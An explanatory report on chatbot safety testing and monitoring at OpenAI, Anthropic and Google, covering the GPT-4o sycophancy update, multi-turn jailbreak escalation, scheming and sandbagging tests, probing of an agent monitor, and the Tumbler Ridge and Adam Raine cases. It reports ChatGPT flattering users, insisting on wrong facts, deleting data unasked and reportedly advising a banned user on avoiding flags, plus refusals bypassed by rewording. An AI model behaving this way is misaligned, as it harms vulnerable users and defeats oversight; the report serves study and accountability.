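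The other study looked at ordinary users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". No person read the conversations. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

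Even among these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier. The signs were common in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would largely hide this group, so a company studying emotional reliance has to look for these people specifically. The study does not show whether the chatbot changed them or whether they sought it out because they already wanted companionship. It covered only conversations in English, and its survey was voluntary.

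This was serious research on a risk that Google's reviewers had raised before Bard's launch, but it came late. The results appeared more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the trial tested a model that was already in wide use.

The two studies also show a weakness in how Strauss and colleagues counted papers. Their search for behavioural risks included the words "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" but not "dependence" or "loneliness", and neither abstract contains any of the search words. Only four of the eleven authors on each paper worked at OpenAI, so the company would have received credit for about a third of each.

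### Finding faults in real conversations

OpenAI's later studies use conversations from people whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

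In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept insisting that it was right. In another, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted whole rows of data, without first asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The method doesn't require testers to think of such cases in advance, which they could easily fail to do. It will work less well for harms that users enjoy, because someone growing too attached to a flattering chatbot may sound happier every week.

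*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of known failure that OpenAI tracked. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, including hate, self-harm, biological risk and emotional reliance. The other eight are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, hiding uncertainty or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The list has no separate category for medical advice, financial advice, political persuasion or discrimination. Some bad medical answers would count as invented facts, but advice can be factually correct and still dangerous for the person who gets it. OpenAI may study these subjects elsewhere, but much of the gap that Strauss and colleagues described remains in this list.

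The company has also tried to predict how often such failures will happen. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the new model write the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of failure. After release, they used the same grader to measure the real rates. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

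The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by at least half, measured as a ratio. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the model would fail as often as its predecessor.

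The forecast for emotional reliance was one of those that missed. It was 10.6 failures per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The researchers had improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, but they made this forecast final before looking at the results. Some of the rise may have come from changes in what people talked about, because failure rates also changed while a single model was in use. Still, the new model failed two and a half times as often as the one it replaced, even though OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance for more than a year.

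## How thoroughly are chatbots tested before release?

OpenAI's forecasts from old conversations are only one part of the testing a new model goes through. Large developers also run automatic tests, hire experts to attack the model and give outside organisations early access. They have added many kinds of test since 2023, but at OpenAI, whose testing is the best documented, staff and outside testers have complained of having much less time to test. Many tests still cover only a chatbot's answer to a single message.

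### The tests behind GPT-5.5

The system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model in spring 2026, illustrates current practice well. The Future of Life Institute summarised the card for its index, and OpenAI added details in its survey answers.

In the automatic tests, the model usually works on a task by itself and a program checks the result. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux computer with hacking tools and several attempts at each practice break-in. To see whether the model could speed up AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments and 30 data-science competitions, in which it had to earn at least a bronze medal. GPT-5.5 did only modestly better than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" danger level for this risk.

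Other tests measure how the model behaves. OpenAI checked GPT-5.5 for deception with prompts typical of ChatGPT use, and replayed tasks from its own coding agents to see whether the model would do something its users hadn't wanted. It found the model "slightly more misaligned" than earlier ones but saw no evidence of severe problems, so it went ahead with the release. A model can therefore pass while doing worse than its predecessor, as long as the problems aren't severe.

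The company Gray Swan and the nonprofit FAR.AI red-teamed the model by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to answer a whole range of dangerous questions. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested whether it schemed or deliberately underperformed. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also took part. OpenAI says outside testers received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. Some testers had a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals that could hide what a model can do.

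OpenAI named only the two government bodies and METR, a research nonprofit, as having no financial ties to the company. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards report about outside tests. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays its testers but that the payment never depends on their conclusions.

Even this long list has gaps. The index found no randomised trial with people in any OpenAI system card since the one for GPT-5. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without the model, a difference that is hard to infer from the model's own scores. Anthropic ran two trials with people for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7.

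The index also found no manipulation test in GPT-5.5's card. Google ran one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which people talked to the model and researchers measured whether their beliefs changed. At its most effective, the model raised the odds of a change to 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. Google judged this below its alert threshold, partly because the previous model had been equally effective. It is strange that OpenAI left manipulation out, given how many people ask ChatGPT for advice.

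The index found nothing in documents from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral about how they tried to draw out their models' dangerous abilities, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The index's reviewers gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment.

#### Testing ordinary advice

Most people who use a chatbot will never ask it about viruses or hacking, but they might ask about a rash. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work at Google, describe an approach to evaluating AI on such health questions.

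Testing starts with multiple-choice exams, which cost little to run but don't resemble real conversations. An AI grader then marks longer answers against written rules, and human experts check both the grader and a selection of the answers. The experts judge accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, since a chatbot could correctly list the possible causes of a symptom without telling the user which warning signs need urgent care.

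Google often adds a pilot or a staged launch as a product nears release. According to the paper, testing can't stop there because people's real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets, and they change as users get used to a model.

### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove that power. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives. They found no procedure at xAI that connects dangerous test results to release decisions.

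Anthropic spreads the decision more widely. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its current policy gives a veto to the chief safety officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The vetoes apply to big advances in ability, so they may not cover ordinary chatbot updates. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time, and thezvi concludes that the arrangement depends mainly on trust.

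Executives who can overrule their advisers won't necessarily do so, and advisers are sometimes wrong. But executives also have to answer for missed launch dates. Such advisers are still in roughly the same position as Google's two reviewers before Bard's release, who could only recommend blocking the launch.

### How long the testers get

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what the company described as more than six months of work to make it safer. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

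In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, according to eight people familiar with the testing. A few testers expected to have less than a week with o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning.

The clearest figures for 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked companies for the longest period that any outside tester had continuous access before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks"; the next option was "more than three weeks".

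| Release | Time reported | What the time covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than six months | All safety work after training, including changes to the model |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week | OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers |
| Two companies' models, 2026 survey | Two to three weeks | Longest access for any one outside tester |

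These figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a fall from six months to a few days, followed by a small recovery. OpenAI spent part of the six months changing GPT-4, and no single outside group tested it for all that time. The 2026 figures are for the tester given the most time at each company, so others may have had much less. However, the people who spoke to the Financial Times compared the same kind of testing over time, and they said that testers used to get months.

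Testers also need enough time for the work. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and he found several new weaknesses (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Three weeks was long enough for an expert to find important problems, but he examined only part of one safeguard.

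Extra time for testing helps only if evaluators are available to use it. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it had limited capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

#### Does automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

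The company has a good case for automated testing when faults are rare. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Testers would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Reading that many would take 100 people 300 days at 100 conversations each per day, so a six-month test by human readers alone could easily miss the fault. Software can read them far faster, and the deployment simulations described earlier depend on this scale.

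But people have to specify what testing software looks for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A faster computer runs a known test in less time, but people still need time to notice something odd, work out what it means and design a test for it.

Drawing out a model's full ability can also take skill. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers often test their models half-heartedly and so underestimate them. In the article's worst example, Meta had used one set of cybersecurity tests to rule out dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the model's score rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta had no good reason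 to conclude that from its own tests. The article covers models from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the companies may have improved since.

Automation can even make a test less informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes this problem with Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide it. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test, the released version will pass even if the underlying fault remains. The easier a test is to run, the more often developers will be tempted to use it this way. They could partly avoid the problem by holding some tests back until training ends.

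Automation is a good reason to spend less time on the tests a company already has, but not to spend less time searching for new dangers. Extra weeks matter most for that search, particularly when a model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

Some people inside the companies hold a similar view. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026 and called for "careful, time-consuming planning" of the kind that nuclear plants and busy airports use. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on making aeroplanes or reactors safe. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, published on thezvi, includes his essay and the replies to it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that practices that worked for 2025's models could no longer prevent serious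 incidents.

### Late and missing system cards

Companies sometimes release a model before they publish its test results. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

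A company that publishes a card late may have tested on time and been slow to write up the results. But until the card comes out, nobody outside the company can check those results, and a fault in a popular product could already be affecting millions of people. OpenAI's reason for omitting a card is also weaker than it sounds, because a model can be less capable than the best ones and still give terrible advice.

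By mid-2026 all five American developers that the index grades had published a card or safety report, so publication has become more regular. The cards are not always easy to interpret, though. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers publish high scores on tests of biological and hacking knowledge and then declare the model safe, usually without explaining how the scores support that conclusion.

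#### Was the tested model the one that people got?

Z.ai, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card.

Google is probably right that the changes were minor, but a developer can't always tell from the size of a change how much it will alter a chatbot's behaviour, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Quickly repeating the main tests on the final version would settle most of the doubt, and automated tools do this well.

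#### Testing before staff use the model

The survey also asked whether outside tests took place before or after "broad internal deployment", when many teams in the company start using the model in their normal work. OpenAI answered "after", and one other company answered "before".

For many of a chatbot's faults, it makes little difference to the public if staff use the model before outsiders test it, and staff who use it every day may notice things that testers miss. The order matters more when the model can act. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers now use their models to write code, run evaluations and produce training data. A faulty or compromised model could distort safety research or plant weaknesses in the next model before any outsider had examined the first.

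OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It told the institute that internal deployment becomes a risk once a model is good enough at hacking, and that it monitors its internal coding agents, including their reasoning. The Hugging Face break-in later that summer showed that a model can do damage before customers use it.

### The flattering update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, almost a year after the model's release. Within days, users were sharing examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. The updated model also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

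The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results looked good. It also tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial could hardly have revealed the fault, because it measured whether people liked a model that the update had trained to be liked.

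None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery, although its staff had discussed the problem. The company had also published two studies of emotional reliance only weeks earlier but, by its own account, had not yet made that research part of the release process.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were worried about its tone, although none identified the problem as flattery. OpenAI relied on the model's good quantitative results instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

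A longer testing period might not have changed the outcome, because it would have produced more of the same good results. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or a rule that made the experts' unease grounds for delaying the launch. The update was also the fifth or so in a series of routine improvements, and it had no frightening new ability that would have prompted a special examination.

Afterwards OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the test results looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that, by its own assessment, GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy. The claim appeared in a report on an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's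 models, but the exercise covered only models that were already public and did not include GPT-5.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

One flattering answer is usually harmless, but a chatbot becomes dangerous when it agrees with someone a hundred times in a row. Tests that grade the answer to a single question cannot detect this.

Anthropic criticized the industry's tests, including its own, in a paper published on 13 November 2026. The company wrote that people who want harmful information often get it by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Ryan quotes the passage in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

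In Anthropic's example of a romance scam, a user says that a recently widowed relative would like to meet someone financially secure, and asks for help. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that each question sounds innocent, but together they show that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A grader who saw only the fourth question and its answer would have no reason to object.

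The paper recommends having a second AI model play the user. This second model bases each message on the previous answer, so the conversation can take a different course every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

This way of grading makes a big difference to the numbers. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 1 percent of the time, regardless of what came before. It would pass 99 percent of single-question tests. Over 20 answers, the chance of at least one bad one is

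1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Both tests use the same chatbot, but its risk looks much higher per conversation because a conversation gives it more chances to fail, as real use does.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. The single-message attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the longer ones between 8 and 88 percent, CFO Dive reports. The longer attacks probably succeeded more often partly because they allowed more attempts. Attackers may also have adapted to the model's answers, or the model may have lost track of what it should refuse.

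Longer conversations don't always make a chatbot less safe. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had mentioned it several times. Even so, 14 percent of the answers encouraged the user to keep talking to the chatbot. According to the paper, none of the studies it reviews isolates the effect of spreading the same warning signs over a conversation while keeping everything else the same. It is therefore unclear how much of the danger comes from length itself.

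#### What counts as a good answer

Single-question tests often count refusals as successes, so a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score but fail to help people who came to it in a crisis. Anthropic's paper calls such refusals a failure in their own right and recommends measuring harmful answers and needless refusals separately. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks the same of researchers applying for the company's $5 million grant programme.

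Grading a whole conversation is harder than counting refusals. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an AI model plays a person in distress for 20 turns. Another model then rates the person's risk at each turn, from none to a suicide attempt, and judges whether the chatbot recognised it. It also marks helpful behaviour, such as encouraging contact with other people, and harmful behaviour. A chatbot that recognises the danger only at turn 18 would therefore get a very different result from one that recognises it at turn 3, even if both end by giving a helpline number.

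The AI graders can be wrong. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that they may pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a safety notice. Companies can check the graders against human experts, but experts don't always agree. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers and agreed poorly, because they weighed safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context differently. A company has to decide which of these matters most before it can automate such a test, and it should publish that decision with the score.

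Developers have had time to work on this. Two and a half years before Anthropic's paper, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) called for tests built around interaction. Developers have made progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes evaluations of users' wellbeing, and Google tested Gemini for manipulation in simulated conversations of several turns. But even a 20-turn test covers perhaps an hour of use. The OpenAI and MIT trial on loneliness and dependence followed people for 28 days, longer than the two or three weeks that the best-treated outside testers got before a release in 2026.

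## What do companies watch for once a chatbot is in use?

Some harms develop too slowly for tests before release to catch, so companies also have to look for them among the chatbot's users. They check individual conversations for signs of danger and study large numbers of conversations together to learn what people use the chatbot for and where it fails.

### From an automatic flag to a call to the police

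OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains what the company does when a ChatGPT user seems to be planning violence. Software first scans what people write and how they behave on the service. This software includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with files already known to be harmful.

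When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or ask for a more detailed review. For a serious breach, OpenAI aims to close the account at once. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

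Most cases end with the ban. In a small number, investigators rate the danger against set criteria, sometimes with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether referrals are rising.

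In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Instead, ChatGPT is supposed to suggest a crisis line and encourage the user to talk to someone they trust. If a parent has linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation. In April 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar alerts.

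A chatbot can respond within seconds, while a human reviewer may not see the conversation until much later, so OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT better at noticing signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update meant to help it recognise danger that emerges gradually. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company said in October 2026 that if a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would become more careful with information that could be misused. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence.

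### Finding patterns without reading the chats

Filters mostly find problems that the company already knows to look for. To find others, a company has to learn what people use the chatbot for, preferably without its staff reading the conversations.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to monitor how people use its chatbot, and described it in December 2024. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a short description. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a description of a few people's conversations could identify them. Anthropic's analysts see the remaining groups, such as "help with job applications", instead of the chats.

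Clio can reveal misuse that is invisible in a single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked harmless on its own, but the accounts had sent hundreds that were nearly identical. The company also used Clio to check its filters, and found that they had wrongly flagged some job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and some Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat.

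The rule that protects privacy also limits what Clio can find, because the conversations of one person planning an attack are unlikely to form a group large enough for an analyst to see. Clio is better at detecting that a chatbot gives many people poor advice about debt, for example, than at finding one user who is about to hurt someone. A company needs both kinds of monitoring, but looking for individual users is much more intrusive.

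### How many users show signs of distress?

In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious mental health problems. The percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (TechBriefly, 2025). The last column applies the same percentages to the 1.2 billion users of September 2026, assuming the rates have not changed.

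| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Adding the rows together would double-count the people who show more than one sign. The weekly numbers also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

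To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then searched real conversations for matches. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, for example by writing model answers and rating ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and warns that small changes in method can alter them greatly. If a detector wrongly flagged just 0.05 percent of users as showing signs of psychosis, it would add about 400,000 people to a count of 560,000. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The detector will also miss people who hide their distress. The true figures could therefore be well above or below the published ones, though even half of 1.2 million would be a great many people.

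Neither the estimates nor OpenAI's earlier study of heavy users shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People with suicidal thoughts talked to friends, doctors and strangers online long before chatbots existed, and some now talk to ChatGPT.

A company can still use such numbers to improve its chatbot. OpenAI used its guides to retrain ChatGPT, and it estimated that unsatisfactory answers in these areas fell by 65 to 80 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52 percent. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different models and conversations. The clinicians' comparison relies less on OpenAI's own software, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

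In its automatic test on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that 91 percent of the new model's answers met its standards. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, and it warns in an addendum to GPT-5's system card that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the other 9 percent that over 100,000 people a week get bad answers.

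As part of the project, OpenAI said it would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide before releasing it. This fixed one weakness that the flattering update of April 2025 had exposed.

### Why false alarms overwhelm reviewers

Finding people who are planning violence is harder than estimating how common distress is. An estimate can be useful even if it gets many individuals wrong, but a company that bans someone or calls the police has to be right about that person.

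Suppose that 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning violence, and that a filter catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The 1,200 and both rates are invented for illustration. This filter would be right about 999 out of every 1,000 innocent people, but it would still flag about 1.2 million of them, along with 960 people who are planning violence.

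It would correctly flag 960 people and wrongly flag about 1.2 million, so only one flag in about 1,250 would be correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take 200,000 hours. If that many flags arrived every week, the company would need 5,000 people reviewing them for 40 hours a week.

The filter fails because so few people plan violence that even a small error rate produces a huge number of false alarms. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, a comparison OpenAI also makes.

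A second filter helps a great deal. Suppose a slower, more careful model checks everything the first filter flagged, and keeps 90 percent of the correct flags but only 1 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Planners missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 960 | 1.2 million | 240 | 5,000 |
| Two filters | 864 | 12,000 | 336 | 54 |

The second filter cuts the number of reviewers needed by about 99 percent but misses 96 more people who are planning violence. It works this well only if the two filters make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag crime novelists, the second will pass most of the novelists on to the reviewers.

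OpenAI's real error rates are not public, but the size of its review team gives some indication of them. In August 2025 the company said that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of people who seemed to be planning to harm others. A team of 50 spending ten minutes on each flag can handle about 12,000 a week, or one user in 100,000. For a small team to keep up, the filters would have to be far more accurate than the first one in the example, or flag only the clearest cases. Flagging only the clearest cases saves time but misses more people who are dangerous.

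Even with better filters and more reviewers, someone still has to decide what to do about a person who has been flagged. That decision is the main question in the best-known case so far.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

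OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, because of conversations about violence, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it had a system for detecting banned users who return but had discovered the second account only after her name became public. OpenAI has confirmed all of this.

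Some OpenAI staff may have wanted the company to do more. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the plaintiffs' claims that OpenAI's software had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that company leaders overruled an internal safety team's recommendation to tell the police. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that some employees urged the company to alert the authorities. The plaintiffs say the decision rested with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

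What ChatGPT told her is also in dispute. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), based on material from her chat history and three sources with knowledge of the matter, reports that after the ban she told ChatGPT what had happened, and it offered tips on avoiding being flagged again. ChatGPT sometimes refused to discuss violence with her, but she could get past the refusals by repeating or rewording her requests. Shortly before the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT deepened her fixation and pushed her towards the attack. OpenAI denies their allegations.

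The report on the second account, if accurate, describes a worse failure of monitoring than the decision in June. OpenAI had found the first account and had people look at it, but then failed for months to notice that a user it had banned for violent content was back and still talking about violence. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that OpenAI had the user's name, email address and internet addresses for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If those details matched, linking the accounts should have been much easier than judging what she intended.

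#### OpenAI's explanation and what it changed

OpenAI said the first account had not met its standard for telling the police, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It also warned that "over-enforcement", or reporting too many people, could distress young users and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026).

OpenAI changed its position within weeks of the attack. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister that under its new rules the company would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). OpenAI would also periodically review how sensitive its automatic filters should be. Global News asked when the referral rules had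 changed but got no answer.

By April, OpenAI had said that a case could qualify even if the user had not stated a target, a method and a time. Altman apologised publicly that month for the failure to alert the police. In October the company announced a regular Community Safety Report, starting in early 2027.

These changes address OpenAI's June 2025 decision, but it is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have received a report about violent conversations eight months before the shooting, and they might have found no grounds to act. But they could at least have combined the report with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

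#### Where the lawsuits stand

Families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and teachers, students and the school's principal filed more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school district then also sued. They want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, and to make ChatGPT safer.

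By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) summarises its arguments. OpenAI says that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. It also says it had no duty to warn the police because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service.

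OpenAI's lawyers added that she had sent about three messages a day from November 2025, down from about 30, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These points could help OpenAI argue that the attack was hard to foresee, but they are less relevant to the June decision, which OpenAI made before most of the fall in use. A user can also prepare for an attack on a school without naming it, for example by asking about earlier shootings.

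On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the case's chat records secret. She allowed OpenAI to black out a name and instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), and ordered the parties to file the lawsuits without most of their other redactions on 8 December. The parties have yet to agree on what to remove from the complete chat logs. OpenAI has asked her to let courts in British Columbia hear the case, and she scheduled a hearing on this for 17 December. Whether OpenAI is liable remains undecided.

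### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody at OpenAI stepped in, ended the conversations or alerted the family. If that is correct, the only response to those messages came from the chatbot.

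In its reply to the court, OpenAI denied responsibility for the teenager's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His parents respond that a safe product should not have let a distressed teenager get around them. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as intervention. OpenAI counts a message that recommends a crisis line, while the family objects that the conversation continued afterwards.

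OpenAI could hardly have a person read every conversation about suicide. At ten minutes for each of the 1.2 million people in its October 2025 estimate, the work would take 5,000 reviewers a total of 200,000 hours a week. But the company could have reviewers start with the most worrying accounts. Hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence of risk than a single flag, which might come from a student writing about *Hamlet*.

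OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, including the alerts described above. It has also begun to predict which users are under 18, so it can give them stricter protection even if they don't state their age. But the alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and parents who see no sign of trouble have little reason to do so.

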